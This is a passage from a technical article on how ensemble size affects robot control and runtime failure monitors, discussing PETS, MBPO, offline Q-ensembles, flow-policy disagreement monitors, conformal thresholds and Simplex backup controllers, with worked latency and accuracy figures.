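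All the samples come from one network with fixed weights, because the material changes too slowly to load new weights for each sample. A deep ensemble would need separate weight cells for each member, and the prototype has very few. Klein therefore used the chip's randomness in simple pooling layers, which average neighbouring values and need few weights.

A network designed for the prototype learned the digits 0 to 8 and then gave clearly higher mutual information on pictures of the digit 9. Klein presents this as a proof of concept and does not report the network's latency or energy use, so it is too early to say whether such a chip could meet a deadline that an ensemble on a digital processor would miss.

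## Ensembles inside control loops

Some controllers run an ensemble at every control step, so its running time counts towards the deadline for that step. Others use an ensemble only to train a single network, called the policy, which takes the current state and outputs an action. The policy then controls the robot without the ensemble, so the ensemble can have hundreds of members without delaying any action.

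Much of the evidence on both uses comes from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that measures success at each step, such as a running robot's forward speed. Many of these controllers also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, such as the position and speed of every joint, from the current state and the action.

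### Planning with five dynamics models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a planner called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which consults five dynamics models at every control step. As in the regression ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, each member outputs a mean and a variance, but here each trains on its own resample of the data. PETS chooses an action as follows:

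1. Sample a set of candidate action sequences.
2. For each candidate, start 20 simulated trajectories at the robot's current state and assign each one to a member.
3. At every simulated step, draw the next state from the distribution that the assigned member predicts.
4. Score the candidate by its average total reward over the 20 trajectories.
5. Sample new candidates close to the best ones, and repeat for several rounds.
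6. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the new state and start again.

A trajectory can use the same ensemble member throughout or switch to a random one at every step. If it keeps the same member, the spread across trajectories can be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

The members' disagreement affects the planner's choice only through the average reward, and the planner never calculates it separately. Suppose a robot can earn 100 by crossing a narrow bridge, lose 400 by falling off, or take a detour for a certain 60. Four members predict a safe crossing and one predicts a fall. With four trajectories per member, the average reward for crossing is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, so PETS takes the detour. A planner with only one of the four models that predict a safe crossing would cross.

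A larger ensemble is more likely to include a network that predicts the fall when most do not. If a fifth of the networks that training could produce would predict it, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of including none of them. That chance drops to 11% with ten networks and 1% with twenty.

### Which costs grow with M

Each step of each trajectory uses only one member, so M does not affect the number of network evaluations:

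$$\text{evaluations per decision}=\text{rounds}\times\text{candidates}\times\text{trajectories}\times\text{horizon}.$$

In a test by Chua and colleagues on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the planner sampled 500 candidates in each of five rounds, using the simulator itself in place of the learned models. The table combines these settings with 20 trajectories and an assumed horizon (the length of a candidate sequence) of 30 steps. Its second row describes planners that combine all members' predictions at every step. Chua and colleagues tested some planners of this kind as alternatives.

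| Cost | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per decision, one member per trajectory | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Evaluations per decision, all members on every trajectory | 7.5 million | 15 million | 30 million |
| Networks to train after each trial | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Networks to store | 5 | 10 | 20 |

In the timing model a + bM, b is therefore close to zero for PETS as long as the number of trajectories stays fixed. Removing members would do little to speed up a slow planner. Halving the number of candidates, the number of trajectories or the horizon would halve the arithmetic.

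Storage matters little here because each half-cheetah model has roughly 140,000 weights, so twenty of them take about 11 MB. Training matters more because PETS retrains the whole ensemble after every trial.

The main difficulty is the number of calculations that have to run in order. Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, a process that *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes as recursive, and each round of candidates depends on the last. With five rounds and a horizon of 30, the planner has to process 150 batches one after another. Chua and colleagues consider control rates below 20 Hz undesirable for robots, which leaves at most 50 ms per decision, or 0.33 ms per batch. The half-cheetah benchmark advances by 10 ms per step, so a physical version that planned at every step would have 0.07 ms per batch.

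A simulator pauses until the planner has finished, so high reward in simulation does not show that the planner could control a physical robot in real time. Results from a test on a robot would need to include the control rate, the ensemble size M and the longest decision time, as well as the reward.

#### More members can improve the scores for free

Because M doesn't affect the number of evaluations, a larger ensemble can make a candidate's score more accurate without slowing the decision. Suppose that P trajectories divide evenly among M members and that each keeps its member. Let σ_E² be the variance between different members' average rewards for a candidate, and σ_A² the variance between trajectories of the same member. The variance of the candidate's score is then

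$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{P}.$$

If both standard deviations are 10 points of reward, the score has a standard error of 5.0 with five members and 20 trajectories. Doubling the number of members reduces it to 3.9. Doubling the number of trajectories instead reduces it only to 4.7 and doubles the computation. Adding members stops helping at M = P, because any further members have no trajectory to simulate.

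The practical benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest. The same ensemble members score every candidate, so part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't change which candidate is chosen.

### Where five and seven came from

Chua and colleagues write that five members and 20 trajectories were sufficient in all their experiments, but they report no comparison with other ensemble sizes. They compared ensembles with single networks on four simulated tasks. Ensembles whose members predicted their own variance did best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart. A single network that predicted its variance came close, and so did an ensemble whose members did not predict theirs. The comparison supports using several members rather than one, but not five in particular.

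Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues published in 2019, moved the ensemble out of the control step and into training, so only the learned policy runs on the robot. According to *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), a randomly chosen ensemble member predicts each step of a short simulated trajectory, and the policy learns from these steps.

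MBPO trains seven dynamics models and uses the five with the lowest error on held-out data, an arrangement several later methods adopted. Training two extra networks protects against poor training runs. It adds computation during training but does not increase the time needed to choose an action. Discarding the two worst networks may also slightly narrow the spread of predictions, since a poorly trained network often differs most from the others.

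### Two, five and ten models for learning from images

Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, trained policies to control simulated robots from camera images. All the members share an encoder that compresses the images, but each has its own networks for predicting the next state, the reward and the long-term return. While collecting data, the policy aims for a high value of

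$$\mu_G+\beta\,\sigma_G,$$

where μ_G is the members' average predicted return and σ_G is their standard deviation. A positive β encourages the robot to try actions whose outcome is uncertain but might be good.

An ensemble of two networks did worse than an ensemble of five. Seyde and colleagues tested an ensemble of ten on only four tasks because of the computation required, and judged five networks sufficient.

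The result for two members may also be due to a smaller exploration bonus, because the formula for σ_G lacks the M/(M − 1) correction and so gives lower values on average for small ensembles. For normally distributed returns, σ_G averages 56% of the true spread with two members and 84% with five. At the same β, the average bonus was therefore about a third smaller with two members than with five, and the estimate was also noisier. A larger β might have recovered part of the loss.

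They also trained an ensemble of five with β = 0, which averages the members' predictions but ignores their disagreement. This table shows scores averaged over groups of tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000. In the first group, the researchers removed all small rewards, so the robot received no reward until it was already doing fairly well.

| Tasks | One model | Five models, disagreement ignored | Five models, disagreement used |
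|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks with small rewards removed | 393 | 603 | 654 |
| Cart and pole with rare rewards | 388 | 192 | 631 |
| Seven other tasks | 470 | 607 | 623 |

On most tasks, averaging five models gave most of the improvement, and the exploration bonus added little. The exception was the cart and pole with rare rewards, where the bonus more than tripled the score. Without the bonus, the ensemble did worse on that task than the single model, possibly because the single model's policy explored by adding random noise to its actions and the ensemble's did not. The scores vary widely between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

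### One, three, five and seven models for offline data

In offline reinforcement learning, the controller learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try new actions. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which most recordings come from altered versions of the robot, some with nearly frozen joints and others with different body proportions. Its method uses an ensemble of dynamics models to learn which recordings follow the same dynamics, then selects useful data for training the policy.

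Researchers compared using one, three, five and seven models on simulated versions of four robots, with five training runs for each setting. A single model gave lower reward than the ensembles. Ensembles of three, five and seven differed little, so the researchers kept three models to save computation.

This supports using a small ensemble to learn from mixed data, but it provides no evidence about disagreement among the models, because the method never uses that disagreement to estimate uncertainty. Going from one model to three probably helped by improving predictions, and in most of the experiments on accuracy, that improvement levels off after a few models.

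### When exploration depends on the variance

Luis and colleagues tested a use where how much the members disagree matters more. A value function predicts the total future reward from a state. The most direct way to estimate its uncertainty is to learn one value function for each ensemble member and take the variance of their predictions. The controller then favours actions with a high average value or a high variance.

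Their alternative first estimates the uncertainty that arises at each state and then adds it up along the states that follow. With u(s) for the local uncertainty and γ for a discount factor just below 1, the total is

$$U(s)=\gamma^2\,u(s)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(s')\right],$$

where s′ is the next state. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the robot never returns to the same state within a trial, this equals the true epistemic variance of the value. In practice the method trains one extra network to predict U.

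The experiments varied ensemble size on three tasks that require persistent exploration. In the first, a single route across a 30 by 30 grid leads to the reward. The second has seven connected rooms, with the largest reward in the last. The third requires swinging up a pendulum that earns a reward only near the top. The direct variance was more sensitive to ensemble size and did better with larger ensembles. The propagated estimate matched or beat the other methods at every size.

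Sampling noise in the direct variance is a plausible reason. Luis and colleagues suggest that the local uncertainties are less sensitive to this noise because they are usually small. Only the pendulum task tested neural networks, because the ensemble members in the two grid tasks were sampled tables of probabilities and rewards.

Further pendulum experiments suggested that a larger ensemble does not always help. Before the controller has found any reward, most members agree on a value near zero, and the policy can then converge to doing nothing. Luis and colleagues suspect that large ensembles need a deliberate source of diversity to prevent this.

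### A failure that more members would probably not fix

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) uses a similar pendulum but penalises every action. Methods that maximise average predicted reward, such as PETS, left the pendulum hanging. Swinging it up is sure to incur penalties, and while the models are still uncertain, the average predicted reward for trying is too low to outweigh them.

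This happened with both ensembles and Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process's variance does not depend on M, so noise from a small M cannot be the whole explanation. Adding members would make the estimate of the average more precise, but a controller that maximises this average would still be unlikely to try the swing.

Curi and colleagues solved the task by changing how the planner uses the uncertainty. With μ for the model's average prediction and Σ for its epistemic spread, their planner assumes that the next state is

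$$\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\Sigma(s,a)\,\eta,\qquad -1\le\eta\le 1,$$

and chooses η together with the action a. It can thus plan for the most favourable outcome that the uncertainty allows, try it on the real system and learn from the result.

Calculating μ and Σ with an ensemble requires every member's prediction at every simulated step, so the number of evaluations grows with M, unlike in PETS. The planner also selects more numbers per step, 23 instead of six for a half-cheetah with 17 state variables and six motors.

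### Why some offline methods used hundreds of networks

Offline learning requires caution rather than exploration. A value network can greatly overestimate an action missing from the recordings, and a policy trained to find the highest value will tend to choose such actions. The robot cannot try these actions to discover the mistake.

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An et al., 2021) first describes SAC-N, a method that trains N value networks and uses the lowest of their predictions, so an action on which the networks disagree gets a low value. On some tasks SAC-N needed hundreds of networks.

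The statistics of a minimum help explain this number. If the predictions are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the lowest lies below the mean by the following amount on average:

| Value networks | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance below the mean, in units of τ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.04 |

Doubling the penalty from about 1.5τ to 3τ takes 50 times as many networks. In SAC-N, the ensemble size sets how cautious the policy is as well as how precise the ensemble's estimates are. Ten networks could give a similar penalty if the method subtracted three times their measured standard deviation from their average, although that standard deviation would typically be off by nearly a quarter.

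The networks also tend to agree too much. They learn from the same recordings, so a small change in the action often raises or lowers all their predictions together. An action just outside the data then receives little penalty.

The second method from An and colleagues adds a training penalty when the networks' predictions respond to a change of action in the same way. The predictions then spread faster as actions move away from the recordings, so the minimum falls faster. This cut the number of networks needed to as little as a tenth. According to the table, doubling τ alone would let ten networks provide the same caution as 500.

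Forced diversity barely helped the language models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. Language models need accurate probabilities, but an offline policy may only need low values for unfamiliar actions. The policy can learn from a penalty that greatly exaggerates the uncertainty, as long as the penalty stays small for good actions in the data.

Hundreds of value networks do not slow the finished controller, but they increase training computation and memory, so reducing their number is still worthwhile.

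### High reward despite a poor uncertainty estimate

Most of these experiments used reward to evaluate ensemble size, and reward depends on the actions chosen. If a dynamics ensemble's variance estimates were half the true variance everywhere, PETS might still rank the candidate action sequences correctly and choose the same actions. PETS also replans from the observed state after every action, so it can correct for a wrong prediction before the error grows.

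Luis and colleagues found that a controller that averaged its value networks and ignored their disagreement was a strong competitor on the pendulum and on simulated walking robots. Controllers that used the direct variance sometimes earned less reward than this one, because the variance estimates were too high and made them explore too much.

Reward is also a poor way to compare sources of uncertainty. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) combined dropout with the trajectory sampling of PETS. The resulting planner earned nearly four times as much reward as PETS and 20% more than MBPO on a simulated walking task. Deep PILCO, an older method that also relies on dropout, did worst and failed on every task except the pendulum. Much of the difference between the two dropout methods therefore probably came from other parts of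 their design.

Chua and colleagues found that the variance a network predicted in unfamiliar states sometimes fell to almost zero or became extremely large, a problem they could have missed by looking only at reward. They fixed it by keeping each variance between the lowest and highest values found on the training data. This improved the planner, but it also prevents any member from predicting unusually high noise in an unfamiliar state, so a warning there has to come from disagreement between the members.

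An ensemble large enough for high reward may therefore be too small for a monitor that raises an alarm when the same members disagree. Chua and colleagues scored their half-cheetah models separately from the reward, using squared error and NLL on trajectories from successive trials, but they always used five members. Repeating those measurements at several ensemble sizes, on states that the trained controller rarely visits, would give more direct evidence for choosing M.

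## Ensembles as failure monitors during operation

A runtime monitor raises an alarm when a score computed during operation, such as the disagreement among ensemble members on the latest camera image, exceeds a threshold. The system then stops, slows down or hands control to a person or a simpler controller.

An alarm that comes too late to act on can be as useless as no alarm. Suppose a glass falls 1.5 seconds after it starts to slip from a robot's gripper. The monitor checks once per second and takes 0.4 seconds to calculate the score, and the gripper needs 0.3 seconds to tighten. If the slip starts just after a check, the gripper tightens 1.7 seconds later, after the glass has fallen. Checking twice per second would cut this delay to 1.2 seconds.

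Researchers usually test monitors on recorded runs of a task. The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm, and the correct-clearance rate is the share of successful runs in which it did not. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates, so a monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

### Comparing copies of a robot policy

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from an ensemble of generalist policies, which are large networks trained on many robot tasks. Each policy takes camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of actions to carry out next, called a chunk.

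These policies generate chunks by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a chunk in ten small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, the direction and rate at which each number should change. Different random numbers can produce different reasonable chunks, such as one that grasps a bowl from the left and another that grasps it from the right.

This makes finished chunks hard to compare, because even two identical policies would produce different chunks from different random numbers. Römer and colleagues compare velocities instead:

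1. Run the policy that controls the robot and keep the unfinished chunks from its intermediate steps.
2. Give the same unfinished chunks and the same camera images to each of the other members, and calculate their velocities.
3. Square the difference between the velocities and multiply it by s/(1 − s), where s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished chunk.
4. Add up the results over the steps, then average over the other members and over several random starts.

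The weight s/(1 − s) comes from a theorem in the paper. With u₁ and u₂ for the velocities of two flow-matching models, and p₁ and p₂ for the distributions of their finished chunks, the theorem gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|u_1-u_2\|^2\,ds,$$

where the expectation is over the first model's unfinished chunks. The score therefore approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two members. The average of this divergence over all pairs is an upper bound on the ensemble's mutual information. Because the score compares only different members, it needs no M/(M − 1) correction.

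The default monitor compares velocities at s = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The last value carries 62% of the total weight, so most of the score comes from chunks that are nearly finished.

On ten simulated household tasks, higher scores went with lower success rates. The strength of this rank correlation was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three policies. The correlation was weaker for the distance between finished chunks, at 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12.

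### A shared pretrained base

Pretraining several generalist policies would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained policy M times on the same data, shuffled differently each time. In one of their simulated experiments, fine-tuning a second copy for 4,000 steps took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

Such copies probably disagree less than independently pretrained policies would. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found this pattern in language models that shared much of their training. If the base policy gets the distance to shiny objects wrong, for example, every copy may output the same bad action.

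In simulation, the number of ensemble members had little effect on how well the scores tracked success rates. That test averaged the score over many starting scenes for each task, so it does not show that two members are enough for an alarm, which depends on the score at a single moment. A small ensemble may produce less noise here than it would for a single number such as a distance, because the score sums squared differences over every action in the chunk.

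### Trials on a real robot

For the real-robot trials, the researchers fine-tuned SmolVLA, a policy with 550 million weights, on 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks. A robot arm had to place a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl on three others, or put a Lego brick into a drawer and close it. They then added unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, to the background and recorded 152 runs, of which 85 succeeded and 67 failed.

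The table gives the results for two members. The alarm time is the average time of the first alarm in the failures the monitor detected, as a share of the task's longest run.

| Task | Failures detected | Successes cleared | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 86% | 71% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Stacking bowls | 64% | 99% | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Brick in drawer | 30% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.49 |
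| Average | 60% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The average combines tasks with very different results. On the drawer task, the monitor missed 70% of the failures. This may be because a slightly wrong grip is enough to lose the brick, and both copies may propose the same wrong grip.

The alarms also came rather late. Runs lasted between 11 and 33 seconds. In a task where the longest run took the full 33, an average alarm at 0.51 of that time would come after 17 seconds. Whether that leaves time to act depends on when the failure became unavoidable, which the alarm time alone does not show.

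### What more members add, and what they cost

Using an NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card, Römer and colleagues also measured how accuracy and running time changed with ensemble size and the amount of computation in the score.

| Monitor | Values of s | Random starts | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total, relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms | 2.48 |
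| Two members | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms | 1.53 |
| Two members | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms | 1.29 |
| Two members | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms | 1.19 |
| One policy and a perturbed copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms | 1.17 |

Any row gives the policy's own running time. With four members, the added 251 ms is 1.48 times the policy's time, so the policy takes 251/1.48 ≈ 170 ms. This matches the time the researchers measured.

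Going from two members to four added 162 ms, or 81 ms per member. This matches the time each extra member needs to process the images and the instruction (about 25 ms) and calculate four velocities (about 14 ms each). The times therefore fit a straight line with about 8 ms of fixed overhead, and ten members would add about 740 ms.

The score can be computed faster without removing members. With four members, using only s = 0.8 did not reduce balanced accuracy. Each extra member would then take about 39 ms, so the same arithmetic gives roughly 125 ms for all three, half the time in the table. Four members with the faster score therefore look like a better choice than two with the full score, although the researchers did not time the faster version.

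The perturbed copy needs no second training run. The researchers added random noise to the policy's weights once and used the same copy in every run. The copy still has to process the images separately, so it saves only 3 ms compared with a second trained member. Its accuracy was 0.66 to 0.68 across a broad range of noise settings, but too much noise in the part that processes images and text brought it below 0.46, which is worse than chance.

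The difference between 0.73 and 0.78 is less certain than it may look. It amounts to detecting about seven more of the 67 failures at the same false-alarm rate. The study gives a margin of at most 0.01 for both figures, but this covers only the choice of runs used to set the threshold, not the variation between newly trained ensembles, which should in theory be larger for two members than for four.

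### Using the time between chunks

The policy and the four-member monitor together take 421 ms, so both can finish while the robot carries out the previous chunk of actions. The policy outputs 30 actions at a time, and the robot carries out 15 of them, at 15 per second, before it needs a new chunk. This gives the computer one second per chunk. An extra 251 ms would be far too slow for a controller that computed a new action 15 times per second, because each action lasts only 67 ms.

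Planning ahead this way bases each new chunk on a slightly older image. A robot can instead start the new chunk as soon as the policy finishes, and calculate the score while it moves. It then carries out nearly four actions before the four-member monitor can raise an alarm. With the fastest two-member score, which takes 32 ms, the alarm comes before the first action is complete.

Long chunks leave time for the monitor to run but make its checks less frequent. The monitor cannot detect a problem that starts just after one chunk's camera image until the next image, a second later. With four members, the alarm can then come as late as 1.42 seconds after the problem starts, or 1.20 seconds with the fastest two-member score. Most of this delay comes from the chunk length rather than the ensemble size.

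If the robot replaced its chunk after five actions, it would check three times per second, or every 333 ms. The four-member monitor with the full score would no longer fit in that time, but the two-member version would, at 259 ms. Four members with the faster-to-compute score would take an estimated 295 ms, which leaves very little spare time for slow cycles.

### Thresholds from successful runs

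Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful runs alone. This is useful because failures are expensive to collect and can damage a robot. An engineer records n successful runs and uses the highest score from any of them as the threshold.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Its highest score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most

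$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With ten runs, this limit is 1/11, or about 9%. Ten runs are too few to guarantee a lower false-alarm rate, unless the monitor never raises an alarm. Using the second-largest value as the threshold would raise the limit to 2/11, or about 18%.

The guaranteed rate does not depend on the number of ensemble members. Adding members may separate failures from successes more clearly, but only more successful runs can lower the guaranteed rate. A rate of 5% requires 19 successful runs, and a rate of 1% requires 99.

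The 9% is also an average over all the sets of ten runs the engineer might have recorded. For a continuous score, the false-alarm rate of one particular threshold exceeds 20% with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An engineer who happens to record ten unusually smooth runs could get a monitor that raises false alarms much more often than expected.

A monitor is needed mainly when conditions change, but its false alarm rate can then exceed the target. Römer and colleagues aimed for false alarms in about 10% of successful runs. The rate was 11% in a simulated pushing task with unchanged conditions, 13% on the real robot with unfamiliar background objects, and 34% in simulated household tasks with changed lighting, cameras or layouts. The guarantee no longer applied in the last two cases, because the test runs differed from those used to set the threshold.

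Successful runs also cannot show how many failures the monitor will detect. Even a random score would satisfy the same false-alarm guarantee. Measuring the detection rate requires some failed runs, even if training and calibration do not.

### A small error rate repeated many times

A false-alarm rate for one check is very different from a rate for a whole run. If the rate is 1% per check and the monitor checks ten times per second, it makes 600 checks per minute and gives six false alarms. Over a 30-second run, the chance of at least one would be

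$$1-0.99^{300}=95\%$$

if the checks were independent. To keep this chance at 9%, the rate per check would have to be about 0.03%.

Consecutive camera images are nearly the same, so successive checks are not independent. An average of six checks per minute still exceed the threshold, but they tend to occur together, so an operator might notice only one or two separate alarms. A threshold based on the highest score in each run treats the whole run as one case, which avoids having to estimate this correlation.

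Even a false-alarm rate of 9% per run can be too high for a robot that works all day. If each run takes 30 seconds, the robot completes 120 runs per hour and the monitor raises about 11 false alarms. An operator who has to inspect the robot every five or six minutes may start to ignore the monitor.

Requiring several high scores in a row reduces alarms caused by a single unusual image, but it also delays real alarms. Requiring three in a row adds 0.2 seconds at ten checks per second, and two seconds for the monitor of Römer and colleagues, which checks once per chunk.

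### Monitors that need no ensemble

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, which combines two scores from a single policy. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. It compares the outputs of a fixed random network with those of a second network trained to copy them on successful runs, which usually copies them poorly on unfamiliar images. The second score is the entropy of a batch of action chunks that the policy generates for the same image. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores, summed over recent checks, are high.

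FIPER needs no failed runs. It used 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real ones. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.78 over the five tasks and reached 0.85 for folding a rope into a pretzel and 0.96 for pushing a chair.

The threshold that gave these results varies over the course of a run, and the conformal guarantee does not cover it. It detected 91% of the failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A threshold that the guarantee covers reached the same balanced accuracy, with 72% detection and 16% false alarms, but its alarms came later, at 0.47 of the maximum run length instead of 0.30. The choice between them depends on whether a missed failure or an unnecessary stop is worse.

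Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) developed *ReAP*, a monitor that learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. Its detector estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images. A second part predicts how the detector's internal representation of the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed actions, then estimates the risk of failure in that future scene. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk is too high. People only have to label each run as a success or a failure. During training, the target risk stays at zero in successful runs and rises steadily from zero to one in failed runs.

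Other monitors read a policy's activations, the numbers its layers calculate while it chooses an action. SAFE trains a small classifier on the activations from successful and failed runs. Another monitor, logpZO, learns the distribution of the policy's inputs and gives unfamiliar inputs a high score. Liu and colleagues compared SAFE, FIPER, ReAP and logpZO on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. The table averages balanced accuracy over the three tasks. The policy alone took 67 ms on the graphics processor used for the timings.

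| Monitor | Learns from failed runs | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | No | 0.725 | 10 ms |
| FIPER | No | 0.691 | 158 ms |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.754 | Too small to measure |
| ReAP | Yes | 0.804 | 14 ms |

FIPER is slow because it has to generate many action chunks, while SAFE uses values the policy already computes. ReAP's detector can run without the policy in under 10 ms, so it can check every camera frame instead of waiting for the next chunk. Checking every frame could matter more than a few points of accuracy when failures are sudden.

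In the simulated tests, FIPER's balanced accuracy was about three to four percentage points higher than ReAP's with two of the four policies, but its alarms came later with both policies. With OpenVLA, one of the two, the average alarm time was 0.81 of the run for FIPER and 0.33 for ReAP, counting each missed failure as 1.

#### How the ensemble compares

No study has tested all these monitors on the same robot, but a rough comparison is possible because both groups used logpZO. In the trials of Römer and colleagues, logpZO had a balanced accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for a two-member ensemble and 0.78 for a four-member one. The four-member ensemble beat logpZO by about as much as ReAP did in its own trials. The ensemble did so without learning from failures, but it took far longer to run.

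In the same trials, logpZO detected 90% of the failures, usually early in the run, while the two-member ensemble detected 60%, and much later. But logpZO also raised false alarms in 51% of successful runs, compared with 13% for the ensemble. On a score that gives more credit for early detection, logpZO reached 0.64 and the ensemble 0.58; a monitor that never raises an alarm would get 0.50. The ensemble is better at ignoring harmless changes in the scene, but if a failure could injure someone, logpZO's earlier warnings may be worth the extra stops.

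#### Activations with names

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to explain failures as well as detect them. Its method, MIND, breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. MIND names a feature after a recorded fact, such as the gripper holding the bowl, if the feature is active almost only when that fact is true. A linear classifier then learns from successful and failed runs which patterns of named features precede failure. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, the monitor can report that the gripper closed too early.

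In simulation with the policy π₀.₅, the monitor detected 99% of failures with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, and its AUROC was 0.991. On the real robot, the AUROC was only 0.70 for placing a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and the margins of error included 0.5, the value expected by chance. An operator had stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings showed little of each failure. The best version detected 8 of 11 failures on the stove task with one false alarm. On the cup task, it detected every failure with the second cup but none with the first.

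These results show the main risk of training a monitor on failures, which is that it may work well on the kinds it was trained on and miss others. An ensemble does not need examples of failures in advance, but it can detect a failure only if its members respond differently from one another to the situation.

### Five detectors and a stop sign

On the road, a warning must come while the vehicle still has enough distance to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examined how well five object detectors recognise a stop sign in time. The detectors were all trained on the same collection of photographs, but they have different designs, so they are not a deep ensemble in the usual sense.

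For each image, the researchers calculate the mean and standard deviation of the five probabilities for the stop sign. They call the situation safe if the mean is above a threshold while the vehicle is still farther from the sign than its stopping distance. For a speed of v km/h, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is

$$\frac{v\,r}{3.6}+\frac{v^2}{250f}.$$

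At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. Rain therefore nearly doubles the distance at which the detectors have to recognise the sign. It may also make the sign harder to see, and Vassilev and colleagues found that bad conditions affected the detectors more at greater distances. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, had the largest effect.

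The monitor's computation time also adds to the stopping distance. At 48 km/h the vehicle travels 1.3 m in 100 ms, so an extra 251 ms would add 3.4 m. This is small compared with the effect of a wet road, but it comes on top of the distance added by every other delay.

The standard deviation alone would be a dangerous alarm score here. The researchers set any probability below 0.20 to zero, so if all five detectors miss the sign, the mean and the standard deviation are both zero, and the standard deviation shows no disagreement in the worst case. The cut-off can also exaggerate disagreement. If four detectors give 0.90 and the fifth falls from 0.21 to 0.19, the standard deviation jumps from 0.28 to 0.36. The safety criterion uses the mean for good reason, but a low mean cannot distinguish a missed sign from an empty road unless the sign's location is already known, as it was in these tests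 but would not be in traffic.

### A backup that does not rely on the ensemble

A monitor that misses 40% of failures cannot be the only protection against a collision. Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, limits how much depends on the learned part of a system. It has three components:

- an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network
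- a simple backup controller, such as one that only brakes, which engineers can analyse thoroughly
- a switch that hands control to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe

The last condition deals with late alarms. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. If the switch checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds and takes 0.05 seconds to respond, the robot can travel another 0.3 m before it starts to brake. The switch therefore has to hand over while the obstacle is at least 1.3 m away. If the total delay were as long as the four-member robot monitor's, up to 1.42 seconds, that distance would grow to 3.8 m, and the robot could hardly move through a narrow aisle.

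Ensemble disagreement can be an additional reason to switch. The robot might slow down when the members disagree about what lies ahead, even if the path still looks clear. If the ensemble misses a problem, the distance check still stops the robot. A false alarm delays the robot but doesn't make it less safe, provided slowing down is safe. A sudden stop may not be safe on a motorway, so the backup there would need to steer the car to the side of the road.

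The protection works only if the switch and the backup have reliable information that is independent of the ensemble. If the distance to the obstacle came from the same ensemble, all its members could overestimate it, and the switch would act too late. A separate laser scanner avoids this weakness, though it can have faults of its own.

The same reasoning applies to a spacecraft that uses an ensemble to estimate its attitude, the direction it points, from camera images. If sunlight reflected into the lens causes the same error in every member, their disagreement may stay low while the spacecraft turns its solar panels away from the Sun. A backup could use simple light sensors and gyroscopes to turn the panels back. The light sensors or the battery charge could trigger this backup, since neither depends on the camera. The ensemble would then make the spacecraft more precise in normal operation,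 but the spacecraft's survival would not depend on the number of members.
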